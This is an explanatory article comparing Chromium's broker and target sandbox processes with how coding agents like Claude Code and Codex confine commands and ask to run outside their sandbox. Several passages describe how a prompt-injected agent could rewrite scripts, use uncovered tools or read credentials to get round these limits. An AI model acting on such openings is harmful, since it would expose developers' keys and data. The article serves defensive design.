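# Broker and target processes in Chromium, and how coding agents ask to leave their sandbox

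## Why a confined program has to ask for access

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a running program can read, write, run or contact. Web browsers use sandboxes because every page brings code from someone else's server, and some of it is malicious. Coding agents have a similar problem. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it also reads a lot of text that the developer didn't write. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns that an agent manipulated this way could change system files, leak private data or download malware.

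A sandbox strict enough to stop this will also block some legitimate work, so its designers have to provide a way to make exceptions. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, a second, more privileged process fetches what the confined one can't reach. In Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a person or a program approves a command, which then runs outside the sandbox.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a broken build. The project is in `~/shop`, where the tilde stands for the developer's home folder. The agent edits some code and then runs the project's test script, `run-tests.sh`, to check the fix. The script needs to read one settings file outside the project, `~/.config/shop/test.toml`. It never writes to that file and needs nothing else from the home folder, which also holds the developer's SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other machines.

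### What a program inherits from its user

A process is a running program together with its own private memory. When the agent runs `run-tests.sh`, the operating system starts a process for it, and the script starts more, perhaps a compiler and a test runner. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes every Unix process as having its own protection domain. An attacker who takes over one process does not automatically control an unrelated one.

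On its own, a process can only compute. To open a file, connect to a server or start another program, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel either does the work or returns an error. *Ostia*, by Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, describes a sandbox based on this fact. Apart from unusual cases such as the memory dump that a crashing program leaves behind, every security-sensitive interaction between a process and the world outside its memory goes through a system call. Unix has many system calls, but a sandbox has to regulate only a modest number of them, and most of the effort goes into files and the network.

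When a process requests access to a file, the kernel decides whether to do the work or return an error mostly by checking which user the process belongs to. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, the numbers that determine its file permissions. In the example, the developer logs in, opens a terminal, and from there starts the agent's harness, the program that runs the language model's tool calls. The harness starts a shell, and the shell starts `run-tests.sh`. Unless something along the way deliberately changes the IDs, the script runs with the developer's own. Windows achieves the same result with an access token, which Microsoft documents as an object recording a user's identity and privileges. Every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy.

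Ordinary file permissions therefore can't distinguish the developer opening an SSH key from a test script opening it. *A Taste of Capsicum*, an article on a sandboxing framework for the FreeBSD operating system, calls this "ambient authority". Its example is the browser, which has to parse scripts, images and video from many untrusted sources while it has access to everything the user owns. The article attributes the problem partly to traditional access control, in which owners set permissions on their files and administrators set rules for the whole system. Neither arrangement was designed for a single application that handles many kinds of information for one user.

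A sandbox removes some of the access a process inherits. The process may keep the same IDs, but the kernel further restricts it and anything it starts.

### Opening a file and using it are separate steps

Reading a file takes at least two steps in the kernel, opening the file and then reading from it, though programmers tend to think of them as one action. The broker design depends on these steps being separate.

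The process first calls `open` with a path and specifies read access, write access or both. If the kernel allows the access, it returns a small whole number, such as 3. The Linux manual page *open(2)* defines this number as an index into the process's table of open files. After that, the process uses 3 instead of `~/.config/shop/test.toml` when it asks to read the file. Such a reference is generally called a handle, and on Unix it is called a file descriptor.

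The kernel checks a file's permissions when a process opens the file, not at every read. According to the manual, a program can even create a file whose permissions forbid writing and still write to it through the descriptor that the creating call returned. The new permissions apply only to later attempts to open the file. The descriptor also continues to refer to the file that the process originally opened if someone deletes the path or makes it point to a different file.

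The sandbox built by Garfinkel and colleagues checks calls that obtain descriptors, such as `open` for files and `socket` for network connections, and calls that modify them. Reads and writes go straight to the kernel. This matters a great deal for speed because a program may read from a file thousands of times after opening it once. A sandboxed program starts with an essentially empty descriptor table. Every later entry comes from a checked request, from a parent process whose own requests went through the same checks, or from another process over a channel that the policy also regulates.

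Processes have separate memory, so they need channels for exchanging data, such as pipes, shared memory and sockets. These are collectively called inter-process communication, or IPC. On Unix, a socket between two processes on the same machine can also carry open file descriptors. The sender attaches a descriptor to a special control message, and when the message arrives, the kernel creates a matching entry in the receiver's own file descriptor table. Provos and colleagues point out that this lets a privileged process give another process access to a file that the second one is not allowed to open.

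Sending only the number would not give access, because descriptor 3 in one process has no connection with descriptor 3 in another. A process can't gain access by guessing numbers either, because only the kernel writes to the table. This is why *A Taste of Capsicum* describes descriptors as unforgeable tokens of authority. It also warns that on ordinary Unix, a descriptor opened only for reading still permits some changes to the file's metadata, such as its permission settings. A read-only handle to `test.toml` therefore gives far less than the developer's full access, but it may give slightly more than permission to read the text.

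### Where a strict sandbox gets in the way

A program is easy to confine if it needs all its resources at the start. It can open them, give up its access, and keep using the handles it holds. Many programs, though, need to open more resources while they run.

The Capsicum developers ran into this problem when they sandboxed `tcpdump`, a tool that captures and prints network traffic. It seemed well suited to sandboxing because it opens its input early and then reads packets in a loop, and confining it took around ten lines of code. But name lookups failed, because the library code that turns numeric addresses into host names doesn't read its own files until the first lookup, and by then the sandbox had blocked access to the file system. The developers fixed this by sending the lookups to a separate process outside the sandbox.

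Some servers need privileges throughout a connection, so they can't do their privileged work first and then give the privileges up. A server for SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, must use its private key again whenever the two sides renew their encryption keys, and must open a new terminal whenever the user asks for one. Provos and colleagues note that either request can come at any time while the connection lasts.

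Coding agents run such a variety of commands that nobody can list in advance what a project's build will touch. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 describes `docker`, which runs software in containers, and `watchman`, which watches files for changes, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Other common developer tools work inside the sandbox but may need to write outside the project folder.

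Whether `run-tests.sh` hits a limit depends on the configuration. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When the developer turns it on, its default settings let sandboxed commands read nearly the whole computer and mainly restrict where they can write and what they can contact. The script could then read its settings file, and the SSH keys too. The example therefore assumes a stricter setup. In Claude Code, the developer can turn on `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, or deny reads of the home folder and then allow the project folder again. For Codex, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that can limit reads to the project and the minimal system paths that common tools require. Under either setup, the script calls `open` on `~/.config/shop/test.toml`, the kernel returns an error, and the tests fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's repair.

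The developer could add the file to the list of readable paths. This works well when the need is predictable, and the script stays in the sandbox. But every later sandboxed command can also read the file until the entry is removed, and somebody has to know about the file beforehand. In this case the developer had forgotten it existed.

Claude Code also has a built-in tool for reading files, which runs outside the sandbox under separate permission rules. The agent might learn the settings this way, but the tests would still fail because the script itself has to open the file.

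### Fetch the file, or let the command out

A broker is a more privileged process that acts for a confined one, called its target, which here is `run-tests.sh`. The script sends the broker a request over an IPC channel to open `test.toml`, and the broker checks the request against a policy, a set of rules for what to allow. If the policy permits it, the broker opens the file read-only and passes back the handle. The script then reads its settings and the tests run. The handle doesn't let the script open anything else, so a request for the SSH keys would have to pass the same check and would presumably fail. Garfinkel and colleagues call this arrangement "delegating", as opposed to "filtering", where a monitor only allows or refuses each call and the confined program makes the call itself.

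The words broker and target come from Chromium's sandbox library. In Chromium's *Sandbox* design document, the browser process is always the broker, and the targets are usually renderers, the processes that handle the content of web pages. The browser opens nearly every resource a renderer uses and copies the handle into the renderer. The underlying technique, privilege separation, is older. A well-known example is OpenSSH, a free implementation of SSH, in which Provos and colleagues had an unprivileged child process handle all network traffic and request the few operations that needed special rights from a privileged parent.

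Coding agents request approval for a whole command. In Claude Code, if `run-tests.sh` fails inside the sandbox, the model examines the failure and may resubmit the same command with a request to run it unsandboxed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an equivalent in Codex. It distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent has to ask. When an action would exceed the sandbox's limits, Codex can request escalation, meaning permission to carry out the action outside the sandbox. The request may be approved or denied by the user, by a stored rule or by a separate model that reviews it. If it is approved, the command starts again from the beginning without the sandbox's limits.

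When an approved command runs outside the sandbox, nobody has to write a broker or predict which files a build will need. This also works for tools like `docker`, whose problems with the sandbox go well beyond one missing file. But the approved script regains the developer's ambient authority. The script, and any program it starts, can read `test.toml`, but can also read the SSH keys and send them to any server. The developer may have been thinking of a single settings file when approving the command, but the kernel has no record of that and applies the same permissions as it would to anything else the developer runs.

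## Split the program and remove the target's own access

A broker is useful only if the target can't access resources without it. If `run-tests.sh` can open any file on its own, it has no reason to send requests, and a malicious version wouldn't send them. The designer therefore has to decide which code runs in the broker and which in the target, then remove the access the target would otherwise inherit from the user.

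### Choosing what to distrust

Chromium's sandbox confines whole processes, so any code that needs confining has to run in a separate process. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* recommends splitting a program into a privileged process that handles input, output and user interaction, and an unprivileged process that works through untrusted data. In the browser, the renderer is the unprivileged process. Its script engine and file parsers are written in C and C++, where one bug may let an attacker run their own code.

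Chromium's developers confined its processes in stages. In Chrome 80, renderers had the tightest sandbox, the graphics process had a looser one and the network service had none, according to Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* (2020). A service might run without a sandbox for a while after the developers moved it out of the browser process, and they planned to tighten the limits gradually.

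Two of the project's design principles explain most of the details below. The developers assume that the target is running malicious code once it gets past a few early calls in its main function. They also let the operating system enforce security for the objects it controls instead of building their own security model. Code inside the target can make the sandbox faster or more convenient, but it can't protect anything, because an attacker who controls the process can change that code.

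The broker also distrusts whatever the target sends. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, an attacker inside a renderer can forge messages to the browser or impersonate part of a browser extension. So when a renderer asks for a saved password, the browser relies on its own record of which site that renderer is showing.

In the Windows version, Chromium's developers give the broker six duties:

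1. Set the policy for each target, before that target starts.
2. Start the target processes.
3. Run the policy engine, which checks requests against the policy.
4. Run the interception manager, which patches certain Windows calls in the target so that they go to the broker.
5. Run the IPC service that carries requests and results.
6. Perform the actions that the policy allows.

The broker should outlive every target it starts. It doesn't need administrator rights or a kernel driver, because the developers apply the principle of least privilege to the controlling code too. An attacker who takes over the broker therefore gets the user's access, but not control of the whole machine.

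### Removing access on Windows

Windows decides whether a process may open a file by comparing the identities in the process's access token, meaning the user and the user's groups, with the file's access list. Chromium gives a renderer a restricted version of the user's token, in which Windows can use nearly all of these identities only to deny access. An entry that grants the user access to a file therefore doesn't help the renderer, but an entry that denies the user access still applies.

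The token also has a second list, of "restricted" identities, and Windows requires a separate permission check against it. Chromium puts one entry on this list, the identifier of a group with no members. Hardly anything grants access to that group, so the developers say it is nearly impossible to find an existing resource the token can open, except those that effectively have no access list. For example, malicious code in a renderer can read and write files on drives in the old FAT format, which is common on USB sticks, if it can guess their paths.

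Some abuses don't involve opening anything, so the token doesn't prevent them. Chromium therefore places each renderer in a job object, a Windows mechanism for limiting a group of processes. The job object stops the renderer from using the clipboard, changing the display settings or creating child processes. It could also cap processor time and memory, but Chromium doesn't use it for that.

A program can send messages to another program's windows on the same desktop, and the system doesn't check whether it should be allowed to. Attackers have used this to manipulate more privileged programs, in what are known as shatter attacks. To prevent this, Chromium assigns the targets to an additional desktop that the user never sees, which uses about 4 megabytes of memory.

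Finally, Windows labels processes and objects with one of five integrity levels, and by default a process can't write to an object at a higher level than its own. Renderers run at the lowest level, "untrusted". The developers admit that this is somewhat redundant given the other measures, but they keep it as an extra layer because it has no visible effect on performance.

The renderer can still call the Windows kernel, and a bug in the kernel could let a forbidden call succeed. Chromium's developers see no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling system services in general, but they have blocked renderers from calling `win32k.sys`, a large part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics.

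### Removing access on Linux

Linux has no equivalent of the restricted token, so Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* describes a combination of other mechanisms. Many of the restrictions come from namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own version of some part of the system. A renderer gets a process namespace in which it can't see any other program and a network namespace from which it can't directly reach the network. A helper process then changes the renderer's root directory to an empty, read-only one. The renderer also loses its capabilities, the separate powers that make up the administrator account's authority on Linux.

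After all this, the renderer still has the user ID of the person running the browser, so ordinary file permissions would let it read that person's SSH keys. It can't open them because no path leads to them from inside the empty root directory.

A second layer, seccomp-BPF, is a small filter program that the kernel runs on every system call the renderer makes. The filter decides whether the call may go ahead. Because it runs early, it also keeps a malicious renderer away from much of the kernel code that might contain bugs. Chromium's developers use both layers because a filter isn't well suited to restricting the network. The first layer also protects confined processes from one another when their filters differ.

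The filter is hard to write because it applies to every system call. Whoever writes it needs a complete list of the calls that the confined code might make, including calls made by third-party libraries. The developers recommend running a broad set of tests inside the sandbox to find calls missing from the list.

### Getting a target started

A program with a renderer's final token could hardly start. Before the main function runs, Windows has to load the program and its libraries, and the C runtime has to initialize. Both steps open resources that are mostly undocumented and may change with any update, so Chromium's developers can't write policy rules for them.

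Chromium gets around this by giving the target two tokens. The lockdown token carries all the restrictions and applies to the whole process. The initial token is almost as powerful as the user's own, and it applies only to the first thread, one of the sequences of instructions that a process can run at the same time. While the first thread has the initial token, it can load libraries and read configuration files without asking the broker. When it has finished, the target calls `LowerToken()`, which permanently discards the initial token. Any other threads have only the lockdown token from the start.

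The target calls `LowerToken()` itself, so the sandbox depends on the target running as intended until then. This is reasonable for a renderer because Chromium's developers wrote its start-up code, and the process hasn't yet read anything from the web. They advise making the call as soon as possible, and always before the process touches untrusted data.

But `LowerToken()` doesn't affect handles that are already open. If the start-up code leaves a private file open, an attacker who later takes over the renderer can use it. Chromium's developers tell programmers to close every sensitive handle before calling it. Library code also opens handles, which makes this harder. The developers discourage the use of COM, a Windows system for connecting software components, partly because it keeps some handles open to make later calls faster. The programmer may not know that those handles exist.

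On Linux, the most dangerous leftover is an open directory. A program can open files relative to a directory it already holds open, so one forgotten descriptor can give it access to the real file system from inside the empty root. Chromium code reviewed in 2013 checks for unexpected open directories when the sandbox starts and aborts if it finds one.

Chromium also relies on this property of handles. The duplicates that a renderer gets from the browser work despite the lockdown token, and they cover almost everything it needs. The renderer reads from pipes and shared memory, does its calculations, and produces mostly a picture of the page. It still exchanges many messages with the browser over Chromium's ordinary IPC, but the sandbox's own mechanism, which forwards Windows calls to the broker, handles only a few exceptions. In Chrome 80, Chromium's rules for opening files let a renderer open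 only the system fonts and any pipe whose name began with `chrome.`.

### Finding the target in a coding agent

The language model behind a coding agent usually runs on a company's servers and can't make system calls on the developer's computer. It requests a tool call, and the tool carries out the action, as the University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code. Neither the model nor the command can be fully trusted. A prompt injection may have hijacked the model, and even if it hasn't, the command may be hostile, perhaps because it runs a malicious package.

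In the usual local setup, the harness runs outside the sandbox with the developer's access, and each shell command runs inside. Codex works this way by default, and Claude Code does when the developer turns on its sandbox. On macOS, both use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing framework. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which relies on namespaces, as Chromium does. The target here is `run-tests.sh` and every program it starts.

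The harness does only part of a broker's job. It has the access that the target lacks, and it performs the first two of the six duties by starting the target and setting its limits. But once `run-tests.sh` is running, the script has no channel for requesting `test.toml` from the harness. The harness detects the problem only after the script has failed.

Network access in Claude Code comes closer to Chromium's design. A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network, so it must connect through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of the requested host. If the host isn't on the allowed list, the command stays in the sandbox and waits for a decision, according to Anthropic's documentation. The proxy makes the connection only if the request is approved, and the command never gains general network access. This works only for programs that use the proxy settings in their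 environment. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore those settings, so they can't connect even to hosts that the developer has allowed.

A hijacked model has more power than the sandboxed command does. It writes the command and can rewrite `run-tests.sh` before running it, so it controls the target completely. It can also call other tools through the harness, including Claude Code's file and web tools, which the sandbox doesn't cover. The sandbox's `denyRead` setting can stop shell commands from reading the developer's SSH keys, but blocking the built-in Read tool requires a separate permission rule. MCP servers on the same machine (programs that give the agent additional tools) and hooks (commands the user configures to run at particular points in a session) also run with the user's full access. OpenAI describes Codex's sandbox as covering its built-in file operations as well as the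 commands it starts.

For the model, the Read tool works like a broker. The model names a file, and if the harness's rules allow it, the harness opens the file and returns the text. The browser does much the same for a Chromium renderer, but in the coding agent, the running script can't use the Read tool.

The shell command may also start with more access than its designers intended, like a renderer with a forgotten handle. Developers often keep access tokens in environment variables, which a new process normally inherits from its parent. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials, so it can remove a variable such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` before a sandboxed command starts only if someone has listed it. The developer can also mask the variable, so that the command receives a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to approved hosts.

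### Moving the boundary

Another option is to run the whole agent inside the sandbox. Anthropic offers a sandbox runtime, still in beta, that applies the Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the entire Claude Code process, and developers can do something similar with a container or a virtual machine. The file tools, MCP servers and hooks then have the same limits as shell commands, so a hijacked model can't get around the sandbox by choosing a different tool.

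The harness is now part of the target, so it can't be the broker. It can still show the developer a prompt and accept the answer, but it can't grant access it doesn't have, and an "unsandboxed" command still runs within the outer boundary. Any broker has to run outside the wrapper, as the runtime's proxy does for network connections. For files, the developer has to decide in advance which paths the agent will need and list them in the configuration.

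The wrapper must also allow whatever the harness itself needs. Claude Code, for example, needs to write to its configuration folder and reach Anthropic's servers. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials. Keeping the inner sandbox on reduces this exposure, because it can confine each command more tightly than the container confines the harness.

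*Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same problem in an early version of Anthropic's hosted agents, where the harness, the credentials and the code written by the model shared one container. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment. Giving the tokens narrower permissions would have helped, but the engineers didn't want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. They moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials for external tools in a vault. When the model calls one of these tools, a proxy gets the credential from the vault and contacts the service, so neither the container nor the harness ever holds the credential.

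The proxy is a broker in Chromium's sense, although it provides access to web services rather than files. A hijacked model can still misuse any service the session can reach by sending requests through the proxy, but it can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere later.

Claude Code's web version handles Git in a similar way. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a Git client inside the sandbox whose credential works only with a proxy. The proxy checks the operation, for example that a push goes to the configured branch, and then adds the real token before contacting GitHub. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the same approach, using what it calls a credential broker, to developers who host their own agents. One key must stay where the agent's code can read it, so OpenAI limits that key to connecting the environment to OpenAI's service.

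These arrangements suit operations such as pushing to a branch, where a service already has a defined way to receive requests. A local build makes its requests directly to the kernel, and the sandbox's designers don't know what most of them will be.

### Programs written by other people

Chromium's developers write the code that runs in the target, so they can solve many sandboxing problems by changing that code. If the renderer needs a new kind of file, they can have the browser open it. If a library leaves a handle open, they can stop using the library or call it at a different time. Their FAQ advises other programmers to sandbox only code they fully control or fully understand. Third-party code might create temporary files or display warnings that the sandbox blocks, and an update might add behavior that nobody planned for.

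A coding agent's shell mostly runs programs that weren't written for a sandbox. The developer can edit `run-tests.sh`, but the script also starts a compiler, a test runner and whatever those programs start in turn. Under a renderer's limits, the job object would prevent the script from starting the compiler, and the lockdown token would prevent it from opening the compiler's files. The compiler also doesn't call `LowerToken()` to give up access after it loads. Even if it did, a command written by a hijacked model may be hostile from its first instruction, so it can't be given a trusted period in which to prepare. The limits have to be in force before the program starts, and they have to be loose enough for an ordinary program to load and run.

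OpenAI's engineers had to work within these constraints when they built a sandbox for Codex on Windows. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that they rejected AppContainer, the system's native sandbox, because it suits applications whose exact needs are known in advance, while Codex runs shells, package managers, build tools and any other program the agent chooses. They also considered running commands at a low integrity level, but the project folder would have needed a low label too, which would have let every low-integrity process on the computer write to it. Chromium doesn't have this problem because a renderer doesn't need to write to any folder.

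Codex uses a restricted token, but a much more permissive one than Chromium gives a renderer, which starts with access to almost nothing. Windows applies the second permission check, against the token's restricted list, only when a command tries to write. The list contains the group Everyone, the current login session and an invented identity called `sandbox-write`, which Codex gives write access to the project folder. A command can therefore change files in the project but not in most other places. For reading, Codex aims to give sandboxed commands the same access as the real user, and its setup program adds read permissions where they are missing. By default, a command can read nearly everything, including SSH keys.

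Codex also handles the privileged part of start-up differently. The harness, `codex.exe`, runs as the developer, while commands run under a separate Windows account made for the sandbox. Windows wouldn't reliably let the harness start a program under that account with a restricted token, so the harness first starts a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, under the sandbox account with an unrestricted token. This program, which OpenAI wrote, creates the restricted token and starts the command with it, so the command never has the unrestricted token.

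The engineers created the separate account to block network access. Their first prototype didn't require administrator rights, and it tried to block connections by changing environment variables so that common tools would contact a dead address. It also placed fake versions of `ssh` and a related file-copying program ahead of the real ones in the search path. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", since any program could ignore the variables and open a connection directly. A Windows firewall rule would block the traffic, but the engineers couldn't make one that applied only to processes with their restricted token. They could write one for a particular user account, so they added the account and accepted that setup would need an administrator's approval.

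Under Chromium's principles, a sandbox must not depend on the target's cooperation and should work without administrator rights. The Codex engineers couldn't satisfy both with the tools available to them. OpenAI still provides a version that works without administrator rights as a fallback, but recommends the version that requires them. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands on native Windows. On supported systems, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, but developers can set `failIfUnavailable` to make it exit instead.

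## Carry a file request from the target to the broker

Code in a target may still need a file after Chromium has removed the target's access. If Chromium's developers can change the code, they have it request a particular service from the browser process, such as a dialog in which the user picks a file. When they can't, perhaps because the code belongs to another company's graphics driver, the sandbox can intercept its ordinary system call and forward it to a broker. The code then continues as if it had opened the file itself.

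`run-tests.sh` would need forwarding, because the script and the programs it starts simply call `open`. Chromium implements forwarding differently on Windows and Linux.

### Intercepting a call on Windows

A Windows program usually opens a file by calling a function in a system library, which Windows has loaded into the program's own memory. That function makes the system call. Chromium's interception manager patches some of these functions in the target so that the sandbox's code runs first. The developers call this an interception, or hook. The code that calls the function needs no changes.

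The interception first tries the original call and sends a request to the broker only if Windows refuses. Calls that the sandbox already permits therefore run at almost full speed. *Allow a special all paths rule in the Windows process sandbox* (Owen, 2017) describes a bug in this step in Firefox, which uses a copy of Chromium's sandbox library. Windows sometimes refused a read with an error code that the interception didn't check for, so the read failed and the broker never received a request. Owen fixed this by adding that error code to the check.

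After a refusal, the interception checks the request against a copy of the policy inside the target. If the policy might allow it, the interception sends the details to the broker. For example, when a program tries to create a registry key (an entry in Windows's database of settings), Mozilla's copy of the library sends the key's name, the access requested and several options.

These details travel through memory that both processes share. According to comments in Mozilla's copy, the sandbox divides this memory into channels that each carry one call at a time. Each channel has a number that records its current state and two kernel events, ping and pong, which the processes use to signal each other. The calling thread waits until the answer arrives, so to the calling code the exchange looks like one slow function call.

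The broker checks the request against its own copy of the policy and then does one of three things:

- It repeats the call exactly as the target made it.
- It repeats the call with different parameters.
- It refuses the call.

If the broker repeats the call, Windows checks the broker's token instead of the target's, so the call can succeed. The broker then returns the result through the same channel. For a file, the result is a handle that the broker has duplicated into the target. Chromium's documentation has no example of the Windows broker changing a call's parameters, but the Linux broker does so in two places, described below.

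### Matching a request against a rule

The policy starts from broad restrictions, such as the lockdown token, and the broker adds exceptions to them. Chromium's documentation gives this example:

`AddRule(SUBSYS_FILES, FILES_ALLOW_READONLY, L"c:\\temp\\app_log\\d*.dmp")`

The first argument makes this a rule about files, and the second allows only reading. The third is a pattern for the path, in which the asterisk matches any run of characters. Each doubled backslash stands for a single one in a C++ string. The rule therefore covers files in `c:\temp\app_log` whose names start with "d" and end with ".dmp".

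Suppose this is the target's only file rule, and the target makes three requests that Windows has already refused:

| Request | Path matches? | Access matches? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `c:\temp\app_log\domino.dmp` | Yes | Yes | The broker opens the file and returns a read-only handle |
| Write to `c:\temp\app_log\domino.dmp` | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read `c:\temp\app_log\crash.dmp` | No, the name starts with "c" | Yes | Refused |

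In newer versions of the library, such a rule is a call to `AllowFileAccess()` with the option `kAllowReadonly`. In Mozilla's copy, this option also lets the target query a file's attributes, and the comparison ignores case, so `DOMINO.DMP` would match too. Mozilla's developers added a weaker option, `kAllowQuery`, for code that needs the attributes but not the contents.

Besides files, rules can cover named pipes (channels that programs find by name), process creation, the registry, and synchronization objects (which programs use to coordinate their work). A request for anything else has to go through Chromium's ordinary IPC, or it fails.

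The broker must set a target's rules before starting it and can't change them while the target is running, although it can give each target a different set. If a broker like this served `run-tests.sh` and the developer had forgotten to include a rule for `test.toml`, someone would have to stop the script, add the rule and start again. But the same limit means that an attacker who takes over a target can't get the broker to add a rule.

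### Why interception doesn't provide security

The combination of interception and IPC is meant to keep code working when the developers can't adapt it to the sandbox. Chromium's documentation states that this combination "does not provide security".

An attacker who controls the target can remove the patches or bypass them by making the system call directly, but the kernel still checks the lockdown token and refuses to open the file. Removing every interception would leave the sandbox just as strict, but some legitimate code would stop working.

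The policy check inside the target saves time by rejecting hopeless requests before they reach the broker. It isn't a security measure either, because an attacker can change the target's copy of the policy to allow everything, or write a request straight into the shared memory. The broker then checks the request against its own copy, which the attacker can't change from inside the target.

Security therefore depends on the kernel's restrictions and the broker's check. Owen's bug was in the interception, and it made a permitted read fail. A bug in the broker's check could be more serious, because it could let a malicious target open a file that the policy forbids.

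### Giving a Linux process its own broker

On Linux, each target that needs system calls forwarded gets its own small broker, separate from the browser process. In Chromium's *broker_process.cc* (2012), the future target creates a pair of connected sockets and then forks, which makes the kernel copy the process. The copy becomes the broker, so the broker is the target's child, whereas in OpenSSH the unprivileged process is the child.

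The process has to fork before it gives up its own access, or the copy would be just as confined. Before the fork, its start-up code also sets a list of the commands the broker will carry out, such as opening or renaming a file, and a list of the files those commands may apply to. Both processes have the lists after the fork, and no command can change them later, so the policy is as fixed as on Windows.

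According to Chromium's *sandbox_linux.cc*, the broker then installs a seccomp-BPF filter based on its list of commands, so an attacker who takes it over can't make arbitrary system calls. But if the broker opens files, the filter must permit `open`, and it can't restrict which files the broker opens. When the target exits, its end of the socket closes and the broker stops.

### One `open` call, step by step

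The GPU process, which draws graphics, uses this kind of broker. It loads graphics drivers, and many drivers open further libraries while they run, so Chromium's GPU start-up code (2017) puts the driver's libraries on the broker's list. Suppose a driver opens one of these libraries for reading, at the invented path `/usr/lib/libdriver.so`.

1. **The filter catches the call.** The driver calls `open`, and the kernel runs the GPU process's seccomp-BPF filter before doing anything else. The filter can see which system call this is, and it can see the arguments as numbers. The path argument is only an address in the process's memory, which the filter can't follow, so the filter can't tell which file the driver wants. In Chromium's *bpf_gpu_policy_linux.cc* (2013), it sends all such file calls to the broker.

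2. **The kernel sends a signal.** The kernel doesn't open the file. It sends the calling thread a signal named SIGSYS, which interrupts the thread and makes it run a handler function that Chromium installed earlier. The handler receives the number of the system call and its arguments.

3. **The handler decodes the call.** Linux has several calls for the same job, and Chromium's system-call dispatcher (2020) turns both `open` and `openat` into one kind of request. It refuses an `openat` call that gives an already open directory as the starting point for the path. The descriptor number of that directory would have no meaning in the broker.

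4. **The client writes a message.** The broker client is the part of the sandbox library that runs in the target. In Chromium's *broker_client.cc* (2014), it can first check its own copy of the list to save time, as on Windows. It then writes a message with three fields, which are the command, the path and the flags that specify the type of access. It leaves out one flag, `O_CLOEXEC`, which tells the kernel to close a descriptor when the process starts another program. That flag concerns the target's own descriptor, so the client applies it when the descriptor arrives.

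5. **The message crosses the socket.** The client attaches a descriptor for the broker to use for its reply, sends the message and waits.

6. **The broker checks the list.** Chromium's broker host code (2014) runs in a loop, reading one message at a time. It reads the command, path and flags, and compares them with the broker's own copy of the list. If nothing on the list allows the request, it replies with an error.

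7. **The broker opens the file.** It makes its own system call with the path and flags it has just checked. The kernel allows this because the broker still has the user's access to files.

8. **The descriptor goes back.** The broker attaches the new descriptor to its reply. The handler gives the driver the target's own number for it as the result of `open`, and the driver then reads the library without the broker.

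If the broker refuses, the driver gets the error EACCES ("permission denied"). Chromium's developers chose this over the similar error EPERM because some existing software expects it, including the standard C library's function for loading libraries.

The filter is in the kernel, so the target can't remove it as it could a patched Windows function. A malicious target could still replace the handler, but the new handler would only receive signals for calls that the kernel had already blocked. The target could also write its own messages to the socket, but the broker would check them like any others.

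The signal can interrupt the thread in the middle of almost any operation, including one that holds a lock or has left data half changed, so the handler can't safely use most ordinary library functions. In *Bug 1603307*, the Firefox developer jld describes other possible failures. If a program has blocked SIGSYS, the kernel kills the process instead of running the handler. If the thread's stack is too small, the handler may have no room to run. These problems are one reason for interest in seccomp user notification, a newer kernel feature that stops the thread and notifies another process.

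### What the permission list checks

In step 6, the broker decides mostly by comparing text. Chromium's file-permission code (2014) first checks that the path starts at the root directory and doesn't contain `..`, which stands for the parent folder. If `..` were allowed, a target with access to `/good/` could request `/good/../secret`, which begins with the permitted folder but leads outside it.

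The code then looks for a matching entry. An entry can name a single file, which the requested path must match exactly, or a folder and everything below it. Each entry also specifies whether the target may read, write or create files. The code rejects any flag it doesn't recognize. It also rejects a request to open a file for reading and empty it at the same time, because Linux doesn't define what this combination does, and in some cases it empties the file.

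An entry can also be limited to temporary files. The target must then create a new file rather than open an existing one. The broker deletes the file's name as soon as it has opened the file, so other programs can't find the file by its path while the target uses the descriptor.

The comparison doesn't detect symbolic links, file-system entries that redirect to another path. According to a comment in the code, if an attacker could replace a folder inside `/good/` with a link to a higher folder, the broker would follow the link and the attacker could reach the entire file system. The target can't create a symbolic link through the broker, because none of the broker's commands creates one, but another program running as the same user could. Whoever puts whole folders on a list has to make sure that nobody untrusted can create links in them.

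The same path can also mean different things in different processes. On Linux, `/proc/self/` contains information about whichever process opens it. If the target requested a file there and the broker opened the path as written, the target would receive information about the broker. Chromium's code therefore replaces `self` with the target's process number. The Linux broker changes a request's parameters in only one other case. When it creates a file, it always sets the permissions so that only the user can read or write it.

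### Which processes use the Linux broker

The GPU process used the broker in Chromium 139, and the network service had code to start one in Chromium 145. Chromium's audio service (2018) also sets up allowed commands and file permissions before it enters the sandbox. The hardware video encoding process in Cobalt, a Chromium-based browser for devices such as televisions, also starts a broker. Chromium's code for utility processes (2011), which starts many of the browser's smaller services, has similar start-up hooks for services including printing, speech recognition and on-device translation.

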